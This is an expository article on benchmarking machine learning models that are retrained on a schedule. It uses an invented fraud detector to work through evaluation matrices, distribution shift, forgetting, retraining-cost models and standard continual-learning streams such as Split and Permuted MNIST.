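# Benchmarks for machine learning systems that are retrained periodically as tasks and data change

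## Models that are retrained on a schedule, and what a test of them measures

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers train it on data they have collected, test it on data they held back, and put it into service. Conditions then change while the model stays the same, so many organisations train a new version every week, month or year. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. A typical benchmark scores one model once, on data from the same source as its training data. That score covers only a small part of what users get from a system that changes version every month.

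In an invented example, an online marketplace uses a fraud detector to give every payment a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. Engineers retrain the detector monthly. At launch it recognises one type of fraud, purchases with stolen cards. The fraud team later adds a second type for it to recognise, card testing, in which criminals make many small payments to find out which stolen card numbers still work. Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account of the payment company's detector, describes the same change in real fraud, from mainly stolen cards to a growing mix of stolen cards and rapid card testing.

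### The update cycle

The cycle starts with collecting data. The detector receives payments immediately, but the correct answers arrive late, because a fraud often comes to light only when the cardholder disputes the charge. Card issuers set a deadline for such disputes, which limits the wait (*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, 2021). When a payment is blocked, nobody learns whether the customer was honest. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) included the delay in a replay of nine weeks of real payments at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, so a model serving in week 8 could use outcomes only up to week 6.

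Training comes next and can be quick. Stripe cut its training time to under two hours in 2022 by simplifying the model. When training is that fast and labels take weeks to arrive, waiting for labels accounts for most of the age of a new version's training data on the day it is released. The team then tests the new version on labelled payments that it kept out of training, and rolls it out if the results are good enough.

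While a new version is being trained and deployed, the outdated model makes every prediction. In *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026), if a retrain starts at time *t*, training takes *T*<sub>retrain</sub> steps and deployment takes *T*<sub>deploy</sub> steps, then the new version takes over at *t* + *T*<sub>retrain</sub> + *T*<sub>deploy</sub>. It then usually stays frozen until its own replacement is ready.

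A fraud detector goes stale as fraud changes. In the nine-week Coinbase replay, Tan and colleagues compared a detector that they never retrained with one that they retrained monthly. The monthly version caught 4.1 percentage points more of the fraud overall. In week 8, a coordinated attack of small payments produced 206 of the week's 235 confirmed frauds. The monthly version caught 9.2 points more of the attack than the other detector, but both missed much of it because they were trained before it began. Retraining more often would not have fixed this, because labels took two weeks to arrive and those for week 8 became available only after the replay had ended.

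Some teams retrain when performance drops rather than on a fixed schedule. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a risk-management system for online shopping that starts a new round of training when the seven-day average of its main quality measure falls 5% below its level after the previous update. Both approaches produce a series of versions, each of which stays fixed until the next update and is used on data it was not trained on.

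### What shifts between updates

The documentation for Stripe's *custom fraud models* gives three reasons for retraining: changes in a business's products, in its customers, and in fraud patterns. Researchers sort such changes by how they affect the probabilities involving the input *x* (everything the detector can observe about a payment) and the correct answer *y* (fraud or legitimate). *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) separates the following cases.

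- **The inputs shift.** P(*x*) changes while P(*y*|*x*), the chance that a given payment is fraudulent, stays the same. The marketplace opens in Brazil, and the detector starts to receive payments in a new currency from unfamiliar banks. What makes a payment fraudulent has not changed.
- **The mix of labels or tasks shifts.** P(*y*) changes while P(*x*|*y*), the look of a typical fraud or a typical honest payment, stays the same. Fraud triples in a bad month. The arrival of card testing as a new category to recognise is the extreme case, since its share goes from nothing to something.
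- **The correct answers shift.** P(*y*|*x*) changes although the payments look as they did before. Bulk orders of gift cards from new accounts used to be mostly fraud. Then the marketplace launches a scheme for corporate gifts, and the same orders are mostly honest.

The types of shift in this list can overlap. Lesort and colleagues class a shift in the label mix among those that leave P(*y*|*x*) unchanged, which is true only if a payment's features always determine whether it is fraudulent. Suppose that a pattern appears in 10% of frauds and in 0.1% of honest payments. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a payment with that pattern is fraudulent about 9% of the time. If fraud triples while the pattern stays as common within each class, the figure rises to about 23%, so the correct score for that payment more than doubles.

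Some shifts are also deliberate. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* distinguishes natural drift, which has causes outside the detection system, from adversarial drift, which people create to beat it. Adversaries react to the current version, so part of the shift the next version faces depends on what the current one blocks. A fixed set of recorded payments cannot reproduce that reaction.

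The damage a shift does also depends on the model. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) sorted a public set of card transactions by date, used the earliest 60% for training and split the rest into four windows of 59,054 transactions. Depending on the window, 54% to 70% of the 376 input features had shifted significantly, and the fraud rate ranged from 3.1% to 4.3%. To test whether the relationship between the features and fraud had also changed, Ozechi trained a classifier to predict which period a transaction came from. Adding the fraud label to its inputs did not improve the predictions, so there was no sign of such a change. On these windows, an unsupervised detector, which looks for unusual payments without using labels, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 on F1, a score that combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A supervised classifier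 showed no significant loss on the same data.

### Forgetting, plasticity and the ways to update

Retraining repairs a stale model, but it can also cause forgetting, which is a loss of performance on earlier data or tasks. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated an extreme form in 1989 with a small neural network. They trained it on sums that add one, then on sums that add two. After a single round of the new sums, it could no longer answer the old ones properly. This happens because a network stores everything in the same weights (its adjustable numbers), so training that changes them for one purpose changes them for all.

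*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) shows how much the order of the data matters. The experiment used 20 tasks, each made of images of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. A network that saw all the tasks shuffled together reached 83% accuracy after one pass over the data and 89% after five. When the same network saw the tasks in sequence, it ended at 53% with one pass per task and 43% with five, because the extra training on each new task erased more of what it had learned from earlier ones.

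Plasticity is the ability to learn new material, and a model can lose it. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes this loss as a build-up of changes from earlier learning until further training no longer adapts the system well. Forgetting and loss of plasticity call for opposite remedies. According to *FIRE* (2026), strong protection of old knowledge can make a model rigid, while too much plasticity makes it forget what it knew. A detector that is too rigid will still catch stolen cards but never learn to catch card testing. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* therefore recommends measuring retention and plasticity together and over time, since a method can score well on either one by sacrificing the other.

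The same work describes a "stability gap", in which performance on old tasks drops sharply when training on a new task begins, then partly recovers. If a system learns while it serves, its users get worse results on old tasks during the drop. Users of the marketplace's detector would not be affected, because the old version handles payments until training is over.

How much of this a team has to worry about depends on how it makes the new version.

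A **continual update** starts from the weights of the previous version and trains them further, mostly on new data. It takes little compute, but it can cause both forgetting and loss of plasticity. The common protection is replay, which mixes stored older data into the new training data.

**Retraining from scratch** discards the old weights and trains a new model on all the data available so far. The new model has no earlier learning to overwrite and doesn't inherit a network that has become harder to train, but after two years of monthly versions, each run has to cover 24 months of data instead of one. In practice, people use the word "retraining" loosely. The retrained models in Dasari's experiments start with new weights but train only on a buffer of recent data, so they can lack old knowledge because they never learned it.

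**Adding tasks to a multi-task model** changes what the model has to do, and a team can combine it with either method. The usual design has shared layers that process the payment and a separate output layer, or head, for each task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave their network one head per task in an experiment where every task introduced new image classes. The marketplace would keep its stolen-card head and add one for card testing. If training on card testing alone alters the shared layers, the old head receives different inputs and can get worse even though it hasn't been changed itself. Freezing the shared layers prevents this, but the new task then has to learn from features that suit the old one.

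Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) note in *The CLEAR Benchmark* that a test is easier when it supplies the identity of the task, which tells the system which head to use. Real payments aren't labelled with the kind of fraud they might be, so a test that supplies this label will overstate how well a fraud detector performs.

### The evaluation matrix

One accuracy figure is not enough to describe how several versions of a model perform on data from several periods. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed testing the model on every task each time it finished learning one. The results form an evaluation matrix, with a row for each version and a column for each set of test data.

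The matrix below shows the invented detector's percentage of correct decisions on test samples with equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments. M1 has trained on data up to the end of period 1, M2 up to the end of period 2, and so on. The balance matters because fraud is rare. Stripe puts it at about one payment in 1,000, so a program that approved everything would be 99.9% accurate on the raw stream.

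| Version | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 90 | 84 | 78 | 72 |
| M2 | 86 | 91 | 85 | 79 |
| M3 | 80 | 87 | 92 | 86 |
| M4 | 74 | 82 | 88 | 93 |

Each row of the table shows how one version performs on older and newer data. M1, for example, loses six points with each later period. Each column shows how successive updates change performance on the same data. Accuracy on period 1 falls from 90 to 86, then 80, then 74, a decline called forgetting. Four averages summarise the table.

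| Score | Cells | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-period | The diagonal | (90 + 91 + 92 + 93) / 4 | 91.5 |
| Backward | Below the diagonal | (86 + 80 + 87 + 74 + 82 + 88) / 6 | 82.8 |
| Forward | Above the diagonal | (84 + 78 + 72 + 85 + 79 + 86) / 6 | 80.7 |
| Next-period | Just above the diagonal | (84 + 85 + 86) / 3 | 85.0 |

An ordinary test before launch produces the same-period score. The engineers hold back some of the latest data and score each new version on it, which gives 90, 91, 92 and 93. Users never get that accuracy, because M1 does not exist until period 1 is over and then handles payments from period 2, of which it gets 84% right. M2 then serves period 3 at 85%, and M3 serves period 4 at 86%. The next-period score of 85 is the accuracy users get between updates, so the same-period score of 91.5 overstates it by 6.5 points.

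The same cells show how much the schedule improves accuracy. If the marketplace had kept M1 throughout, accuracy in periods 2 to 4 would have been 84%, 78% and 72%, an average of 78%, so updating adds seven points. A delay of one period removes most of the gain. If labels and rollout took a whole extra period, M1 would serve period 3 and M2 would serve period 4. Accuracy in those two periods would average 78.5%, compared with 85.5% with prompt updates and 75% with no updates.

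The gap also appears in real data, though it is often smaller than in invented examples. Lin and colleagues built their benchmark from dated photographs that people uploaded between 2004 and 2014. Every method they tried was 0.5 to 2.8 points more accurate on held-back photographs from the training period than on photographs from the following period. The choice of test period could also change which method looked better. In one comparison of two methods that reuse stored examples, A-GEM scored higher than plain replay on the same period (91.9% to 91.7%) but lower on the next (90.7% to 90.9%). These margins are tiny, but benchmark rankings often depend on margins of this size.

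The proposed remedy, known as test-then-train, is to test each version on the next period's data and then train on that data. All the labelled data can be used for both testing and training, whereas the older practice reserved 30% of each period's data for testing only. The drawback is that no old data is left out of training, so the lower half of the matrix can no longer be used to measure forgetting.

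A cell can hold a valid measurement of performance that no deployed service could have delivered. Ozechi's best F1 on the first window, 0.30, came from a detector trained on the third window, whose data did not exist when the first window's payments took place. A bank could have used that detector on the fourth window, but the improvement there was smaller, with an F1 of 0.22 against 0.20 for the detector that was never retrained.

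Readers also have to check which formula a paper uses, because the same name can refer to different ones. Lin and colleagues compute "backward transfer" as the average of the cells below the diagonal, which is 82.8 here. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, average the same cells after subtracting the results of a reference model trained on all the data, a difference called regret. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato take the last version's score on each earlier task and subtract the score from when the model had just learned it, which gives −9.7. *FreeMOCA* (2026), on detecting malicious software, makes that subtraction for every later version and would report −7.8. Definitions of "forward transfer" vary too. Lin and colleagues average all the cells above the diagonal, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato subtract the accuracy of an untrained network from the next-period score.

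Which average to report as the main result depends on how people use the system. Lesort and colleagues distinguish the performance of the final model from cumulative performance, which is measured by testing each version on the data that arrive next. Final performance would be the average of the bottom row, 84.25, and it suits a model that will stay fixed and handle both old and new cases. A detector retrained monthly is fixed between updates, but its performance over a year is cumulative.

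The diagonal's rise from 90 to 93 may reflect an easier period 4 rather than healthy plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) rejects measuring plasticity by the score on each new task as it arrives, because that works only if the tasks are equally hard. Subtracting a reference model's score, as regret does, is one way to correct for differences in difficulty.

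New tasks complicate the matrix. If card testing arrives in period 3, M1 and M2 have no output for it, and the benchmark's designers must decide whether to count those cells as failures or leave them empty. Counting them as failures lowers the forward score for a reason unrelated to ageing, but leaving them empty hides the fact that users had no protection. The sensible course is to use a separate matrix for each task and mark the date the task arrived.

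### What a realistic benchmark has to reproduce

A benchmark for the marketplace's detector, or for any other model retrained on a schedule, has to reproduce repeated updates, the arrival of new tasks, and shifts in the data between updates.

Testing after one update is not enough because the losses accumulate. In the invented matrix, the first update lowers the score on period 1 by four points, and the next two lower it by six each. A test that stopped after M2 would have measured a quarter of the eventual loss.

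A benchmark for these systems has to include both new tasks and shifting data, but well-known benchmarks tend to offer only one. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, the photographs change over the years, but the 11 classes stay the same. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato made a series of image tasks from an existing dataset. Each task introduces new classes, but the general character of the images hardly changes.

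The shift must also be large enough to lower the performance of a model that nobody updates. Dasari screened five datasets for experiments on retraining and rejected three, including the card transactions that Ozechi used. At the midpoint of that dataset, 190 of 428 features had shifted, but the models' performance did not consistently fall. On such data, a team that never retrains can score as well as one that retrains every month, so the benchmark cannot be used to distinguish good updates from pointless ones.

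## Theory: the cost of retraining against the cost of an outdated model

An update can improve accuracy and still cost more than the improvement is worth. Retraining takes computing power and people's time to collect and clean the data, and every release carries some risk. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) add the cost of retraining to the cost of errors, so that retraining schedules can be ranked by their total cost.

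### A single cost for retraining and errors

In each period, the team either retrains or keeps the version it has. The cost of a whole schedule is

*C* = *α* × (number of retrainings) + (sum over all periods of the error rate of the version in service)

The parameter *α* is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If a retraining costs *c*, an error costs *e* and the model makes *N* predictions per period, then *α* = *c*/(*eN*). Suppose the marketplace checks 100,000 payments a month, a wrong decision costs it $5 on average and a retraining costs $35,000. Getting every payment wrong for a month would cost $500,000, so *α* is 0.07, and a retraining pays for itself if it prevents errors on 7% of one month's payments. Cash App, the payment company where some of the researchers work, describes *α* in its summary, *When to Retrain a Machine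 Learning Model*, as the dollar value of a percentage point of accuracy. That is misleading, because *α* falls as accuracy becomes more valuable.

This example uses the error rates from the evaluation matrix of the invented fraud detector. M1 is in service, and the team decides whether to retrain in each of periods 2, 3 and 4. In this formulation, the team uses a retrained model in the same period it retrains, so if it retrains in period 3, it uses M3 for period 3.

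| Retrainings | Best timing | Summed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 + 0.22 + 0.28 = 0.66 | 0.66 |
| One | Period 3 | 0.16 + 0.08 + 0.14 = 0.38 | 0.38 + *α* |
| Two | Any two periods | 0.31 | 0.31 + 2*α* |
| Three | Every period | 0.09 + 0.08 + 0.07 = 0.24 | 0.24 + 3*α* |

The first retraining reduces the summed error by 0.28, and each further one reduces it by 0.07. Three retrainings are therefore best when *α* is below 0.07, one is best between 0.07 and 0.28, and none is best above 0.28. Two are never better than both one and three. A single retraining leaves a summed error of 0.38 in period 3, but 0.45 in period 2 or period 4. In period 2 the old model is not yet very outdated, and in period 4 there is little time left to use the new one.

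Assuming that a new model is used in its own period overstates the benefit of retraining. If M2 is not deployed until period 3 and M3 not until period 4, as in the marketplace's real cycle, the summed errors are 0.66 with no retraining, 0.52 with one and 0.45 with two. One retraining is then worthwhile only if *α* is below 0.14, half the earlier threshold.

### How many retrainings can pay

Regol and colleagues also give an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the best schedule, which is *T* − √(*α*/*L*) in the preprint of their paper (Proposition 3.1). Here *T* is the number of periods with a decision, and *L* is the largest difference in error rate, on the same test period, between models trained in consecutive periods. Without forecasting anything, a team with rough estimates of *α* and *L* could use such a limit to rule out retraining.

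The printed limit on the number of retrainings is wrong. In the example, *T* is 3 and *L* is 0.07. At *α* = 0.05 the formula gives a limit of about 2.15, or at most two retrainings, but three retrainings have a lower total cost (0.39) than two (0.41). When *T* is 1, the formula rules out retraining for any positive *α*, even if retraining would lower the error rate by *L* and *α* is smaller than *L*.

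The mistake is in the last step of the proof. The appendix shows that going from *r* retrainings to *r* + 1 can lower the summed errors by at most *L*(*T* − *r*)², so an extra retraining cannot be worthwhile once that quantity is below *α*. This happens when *r* is greater than *T* − √(*α*/*L*), but the proof reverses this inequality. With the inequality corrected, the argument gives a limit of *T* + 1 − √(*α*/*L*) on the number of retrainings.

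A more careful count gives a limit that is tighter whenever *α* exceeds *L*. Suppose that one retraining in the best schedule came *a* periods after the previous one and that its model served for *b* periods. Without that retraining, the older model would also serve for those *b* periods, with an error rate at most *aL* higher in each. Removing the retraining would therefore save *α* and add at most *abL* to the summed errors. Because the schedule was already the best, *abL* must be at least *α*. Since *ab* is never more than ((*a* + *b*)/2)², *a* + *b* is at least 2√(*α*/*L*).

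A schedule with *r* retrainings has *r* + 1 gaps, counting the one before the first retraining and the one after the last, and they add up to *T* + 1 periods. Apart from *a* and *b* there are *r* − 1 gaps of at least one period each, which leaves at most *T* + 2 − *r* periods for *a* + *b*. Hence

*r* ≤ *T* + 2 − 2√(*α*/*L*)

If the right-hand side is below 1, the best schedule has no retraining. In the example, this happens when *α* exceeds 0.28, exactly the value at which the best schedule switches to no retraining. The limit can be loose at smaller values of *α*. At *α* = 0.1, it allows two retrainings, but the best schedule has one.

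In *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates*, Sima, Wu and colleagues (2026) study how few retrainings are enough, without assigning a cost to each one. Without distribution shift, a team that retrains at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can expect at most twice as many errors as if it retrained at every step. The only condition on the model is that its expected error does not rise with more data. Over two years, a detector retrained in months 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would meet that guarantee with five retrainings instead of 24. The model from month 8, for example, serves for eight months. Its expected error rate is no higher than the rates that monthly retraining would have produced in the previous four months, so over its eight months it should make at most twice as many errors as monthly retraining would have made in those four.

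A test stream without shift thus favors methods that retrain less and less often. Sima and colleagues extend their results to abrupt and gradual shifts, but also prove that, without prior information, no single rule can come close to the best schedule in every environment. A retraining rule that does well on one stream may therefore do badly on another.

### Deciding without knowing the future

The best schedules above depend on error rates that a team learns only afterwards. Teams often retrain instead whenever a statistical test detects a shift. One such test, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent observations, often the model's errors, and raises an alarm when the newer part differs from the older part by more than chance would explain.

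A detected shift does not mean that retraining will help, as *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes. The cause may be a fault in the data. If a payment processor starts sending amounts in cents instead of dollars, a detector will report a large shift, and retraining will fit the model to the fault. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) therefore also lets the system alert a person or go back to an earlier version.

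Triggers can also waste retrainings. Dasari ran 3,933 simulations that limited each policy to a fixed number of retrainings. When models stayed frozen between retrainings, a fixed schedule beat both ADWIN and an error threshold after abrupt and gradual shifts, by 8.6 to 16 percentage points on synthetic data. The error threshold used most of its retrainings on noise before the shift, and ADWIN did not detect gradual shifts. On a card transaction dataset that Dasari rejected for the main experiments, ADWIN used all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 calibration runs. Triggers beat the schedule only when conditions alternated between two states. When the model also learned from each labelled example as it arrived, no policy beat never retraining by a practically significant margin. That result assumes a simple linear model and labels that are available immediately, which they are not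 in fraud detection.

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends retraining when the probability of a shift exceeds the cost of an unnecessary retraining divided by the cost of keeping a stale model. If an unnecessary retraining costs 0.14 (*α*) and retraining after a real shift would save 0.28, the team should retrain when the probability of a shift is above 50%. The rule assumes that a shift either happens or doesn't and that retraining removes the whole loss, so it can't be used to choose between period 3 and period 4 when the model is steadily becoming outdated.

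In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) estimate the loss from an outdated model with a method called CARA. It measures the current model's errors on newly labelled data, giving more weight to errors on cases similar to users' current queries. If a property firm's customers ask only about mansions, a change in the prices of studio flats is no reason to retrain. CARA then subtracts the same estimate for the model's training data. The difference is the staleness cost, and the cost of retraining is expressed in the same unit. For example, an administrator might count five seconds of training as equal to 150 wrong answers.

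One version of CARA retrains when the staleness cost passes a threshold, another when the accumulated staleness cost does, and a third at fixed intervals. Each sets its threshold or interval to minimise total cost on past data. This matters because the obvious rule, to retrain when the current period's saving exceeds the retraining cost, leaves out what the new model will save later. At *α* = 0.2 in the invented example, that rule delays retraining until period 4 and gives a total cost of 0.65, compared with 0.58 for retraining in period 3.

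The staleness cost measures how much worse the old model has become, but the decision to retrain depends on how much better a new one would be. If a period is harder for every model, the staleness cost rises even though retraining would not help. The staleness cost can also understate the benefit of retraining. In the invented matrix, M1's error rate rises by 18 points from period 1 to period 4, but replacing it with M4 would lower the rate by 21 points.

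On three real datasets, averaged over a range of retraining costs, the threshold version of CARA cost 6% to 26% more than the best schedule in hindsight, while ADWIN cost 74% to 286% more. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis state in their abstract that CARA was also more accurate than the shift triggers, but their averages do not support this. On a forest-cover dataset, CARA reached 66% accuracy with 17 retrainings, while ADWIN reached 80% with 43. CARA reduced its total cost there by retraining less often and accepting more errors. The cost measure also treats a new model as free of staleness in the batch where the system retrains it, but the accuracy measure uses that model only from the next batch.

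### Forecasting the matrix

UPF, the method that Regol and colleagues propose, predicts the missing cells of the evaluation matrix with a linear regression. The regression estimates an error rate from the period of the training data, the period of the test data, the gap between them and the size of the most recent shift in the average inputs. UPF turns each estimate into a probability distribution and adds up the possible future costs of retraining now and of waiting. To limit the cost of bad outcomes, it picks the option whose total is lower at the 95th percentile. It refits the regression with the new results after every period.

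Regol and colleagues fitted the forecaster on seven periods, which gave it only 21 error rates to learn from, and tested retraining decisions on eight later periods. They repeated the tests at ten values of *α*, from zero to the point at which never retraining would be best even with perfect foresight. The table gives the area under the curve of cost against *α*, so lower is better. Numbers are comparable only within a row because the range of *α* differs between datasets.

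| Dataset | UPF | Best alternative | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.578 | 2.715 (CARA, cumulative) | 2.422 |
| Flight delays | 2.287 | 2.275 (CARA, threshold) | 2.230 |
| Yelp review spam | 0.1293 | 0.1294 (CARA, threshold) | 0.1275 |
| Game reviews | 0.3189 | 0.3202 (CARA, threshold) | 0.3170 |
| Wildlife photographs | 3.050 | 3.737 (ADWIN) | 2.497 |
| Synthetic, inputs shift | 0.3829 | 0.3841 (CARA, threshold) | 0.3724 |
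| Synthetic, correct answers shift | 0.0668 | 0.0726 (CARA, threshold) | 0.0627 |

UPF was best on six of the seven datasets. On the electricity data, the wildlife photographs and the synthetic data with shifting answers, it closed roughly half of the gap between the best alternative and perfect foresight. Its lead was under half a percent on the Yelp data, the game data and the other synthetic data. The wildlife result comes from three trials, and the others come from ten.

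On the electricity data at *α* = 0.1, UPF had a lower cost than the threshold version of CARA because it retrained more often. UPF retrained 2.5 times on average and cost 2.24, while CARA hardly retrained at all and cost 2.73. Perfect foresight would have retrained 5.6 times, for a cost of 1.93. At *α* = 0.9 the comparison is less convincing. CARA and perfect foresight both never retrained, so they should have had the same cost, but the reported figures are 2.78 and 2.68. The methods probably did not run on identical sequences. UPF cost 2.69, so its apparent lead of 0.09 over CARA is no larger than this 0.10 discrepancy, which scheduling cannot explain.

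UPF's advantage is clearer in some of the further tests in the conference version by Regol and colleagues. When the methods had only two earlier periods to learn from, CARA's cost on the synthetic data with shifting inputs was more than 2.6 times UPF's, though CARA did slightly better on the electricity data. On the game reviews at low *α*, however, UPF retrained about as often as it should have but at the wrong times, and it did worse than methods that retrained more often. An error in *α* did little harm on that dataset unless it was large.

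### Whether old performance should count

The cost function counts a version's errors only on data at least as recent as its training data. It therefore excludes the cells below the diagonal of the evaluation matrix, and forgetting raises the cost only if old kinds of data return. Much research on continual learning, by contrast, treats forgetting as a failure in itself.

Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, argue that this goal rests on the unstated assumption that future tasks will resemble past ones. They compare two extremes, a joint learner that trains on a mixture of all the tasks so far and an independent learner that resets at each new task and trains only on that task. Both take the same number of training steps with the same amount of data per step, so the joint learner has to use part of its training on old data. They measure average lifelong error,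 which is the average error on each next observation as it arrives.

Lanzillota and colleagues define transfer efficiency as the independent learner's error minus the joint learner's, so a positive value means that the old data help. A learner that resets makes extra errors early in the new task, but old data that conflict with that task give the joint learner a permanent bias. Under their assumptions, there is therefore a critical task duration beyond which keeping the old data does more harm than good. To use invented numbers, if a reset causes the fraud detector to make 300 extra errors in total, and conflicting old data cause one extra error per 100 payments, then keeping the old data is better for a task that lasts fewer than 30,000 payments and worse for a longer one.

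In the marketplace, some old data helps the detector and some harms it. Last year's stolen-card frauds still help it recognise stolen cards, but last year's gift-card orders make it block similar orders that now come from honest corporate customers. A sensible compromise is to train on a window of recent tasks, which in a test with controlled drift worked better than using all the old data or none of it.

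There is still a case for retention. Lanzillota and colleagues restrict their claim to performance on incoming data, and they accept the joint learner as the standard where memory matters for other reasons. A bank, for instance, may need accuracy on old data to re-examine last year's disputed payments. Short benchmarks can also make forgetting look harmless. If a type of fraud vanishes in period 2 and comes back in period 6, a benchmark that ends at period 4 will miss the harm of forgetting it. On balance, retention is worthwhile to the extent that old cases are likely to return or that somebody still needs answers about them. Benchmark designers should state how often they expect that to happen and report backward scores separately, since adding them to the total with equal weight would assume that every past period matters as much as the next one.

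### What a benchmark has to record

A method that decides when to retrain may keep any version of a model for any length of time, so a benchmark that tests it must score every version on every later period. In the invented example, nine cells of the matrix are enough to calculate the cost of all eight possible schedules. In the UPF tests, which have eight decision periods, 44 cells cover all 256 schedules, so nobody has to run each schedule separately. The same cells also show the results of rolling back to an older version, an option that Regol and colleagues' formulation leaves out.

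This shortcut works only for retraining from scratch, where the model produced in period 4 is the same whatever the team did before. With continual updates, an M4 that continues from M3 has different weights from an M4 that continues from M1, and their error rates can differ too. Three decisions about whether to retrain can then lead to seven different retrained models instead of three, and eight decisions can lead to 255 instead of eight. Regol and colleagues allow retraining to start from an earlier model, but their notation identifies a model only by the period in which the team trained it. A benchmark for continual updates has to train the models for each method's own sequence of decisions, which takes far more computation.

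A benchmark must also specify the range of cost ratios, because the ranking of methods can reverse within it. On the electricity data, a sensitive setting of ADWIN had a lower cost than the threshold version of CARA at *α* = 0.1 (2.39 against 2.73) but a higher cost at *α* = 0.9 (3.32 against 2.78). An average over *α* hides this reversal and depends on where the range ends. Regol and colleagues ended it at 1 for electricity and at 0.1 for Yelp. Designers should fix the range before testing, justify it using real teams' costs, and publish the result at each value.

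Two methods can have the same total cost even though one may have chosen good times to retrain and the other only a good number of retrainings. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) separates the effect of timing from the effect of number by comparing its method with a fixed schedule that retrains equally often. A benchmark with the full set of cells can include this comparison for every method with almost no extra computation.

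## Benchmarks assembled from existing datasets and tasks

The easiest way to obtain a stream is to build one from a familiar dataset. Researchers cut the dataset into pieces or alter copies of it, then give these to a model in a fixed order. They can fill in the evaluation matrix without waiting for months to pass, and they know exactly what changed between periods because they made the changes themselves.

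### How the standard streams work

Permuted MNIST is one of the well-known streams built from MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, used a version with ten tasks. For each task they drew one random rearrangement of the 1,024 pixel positions and applied it to every image, so every task contains all ten digits in a new scrambled form. The marketplace's fraud detector would face something similar if the payment processor shuffled the columns of its data feed every month while fraud stayed the same.

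Split MNIST divides the MNIST dataset by class without changing the images. The model learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on through five tasks. Split CIFAR does the same with small colour photographs. Researchers often divide CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, into 10 tasks of ten classes or 20 tasks of five.

For CORe50, Lomonaco and Maltoni (2017) filmed 50 household objects in 11 sessions with different backgrounds and lighting instead of reusing existing images. Their web page *Continuous Learning Benchmarks* describes three types of stream made from these recordings, in which new batches contain known objects in new poses and surroundings, new objects, or both. The mixed type is closest to the marketplace, where stolen-card fraud keeps taking new forms after card testing appears. When they wrote the page, almost all published studies used only new classes.

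### What the model must answer

The same stream can be an easy or a very hard test, depending on what the model has to infer. Van de Ven and Tolias distinguish three scenarios. In task-incremental learning, the model is given the task each test item belongs to. In domain-incremental learning, it is not given the task but can answer without identifying it. In class-incremental learning, it must choose among all the classes introduced so far.

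In the task-incremental scenario, a model shown a 4 from Split MNIST must decide whether it is a 4 or a 5. In the domain-incremental scenario, the model must decide whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, that is, whether it is even or odd. In the class-incremental scenario, it must decide which of the ten digits the image shows. A fraud detector that gives every payment a single risk score is in the domain-incremental scenario, while one that must name the type of fraud is in the class-incremental scenario.

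The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, that van de Ven and Tolias reported over all five tasks at the end of training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) slows changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Generative replay uses a second network to produce imitations of old images instead of storing the originals.

| Training method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
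|---|---|---|---|
| Continual update, no protection | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
| Generative replay | 99.6 | 96.8 | 91.8 |
| Training on all data so far | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

The unprotected model's last two scores are what near-total forgetting would produce. A model that gets the final pair right and guesses on the other four scores 60% on the even-or-odd question, and a model that always answers 8 or 9 gets at most two of the ten digits right. EWC nearly solves the task-incremental test but fails the class-incremental one, which helps explain why earlier papers had come to opposite conclusions about it. Tuning also played a part, as Van de Ven and Tolias got good task-incremental results from EWC with protection several orders of magnitude stronger than researchers usually tried.

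Results also depend on the stream, even within a single scenario. In the domain-incremental scenario, EWC reached 94% on Permuted MNIST but only 64% on Split MNIST. A claim that a method "prevents forgetting" therefore means little unless it specifies both the stream and the scenario.

### Where these streams depart from practice

In a Split stream, old classes disappear from the training data when new ones arrive and never return, yet the final test gives every class equal weight. In the marketplace, stolen-card fraud would stop on the day card testing began, but the detector's final grade would still depend equally on both. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania object in *GDumb* (2020) that almost all the recent work they reviewed assumed such disjoint tasks. They add that the usual measures of forgetting also depend on this assumption and fail when classes mix across task boundaries.

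Permuted MNIST has a different fault, which is that its tasks don't resemble one another. Learning without Forgetting, one of the methods in the comparison by van de Ven and Tolias, stores no old images. It labels the new images with the old model's predictions and trains on those labels as well, so it can only work if new inputs look somewhat like old ones. In the domain-incremental scenario, it raised accuracy on Split MNIST from 59% to 72% but lowered it on Permuted MNIST from 79% to 73%. A benchmark made of random permutations would therefore lead a fraud team to underestimate such a method, because this month's payments look a lot like last month's.

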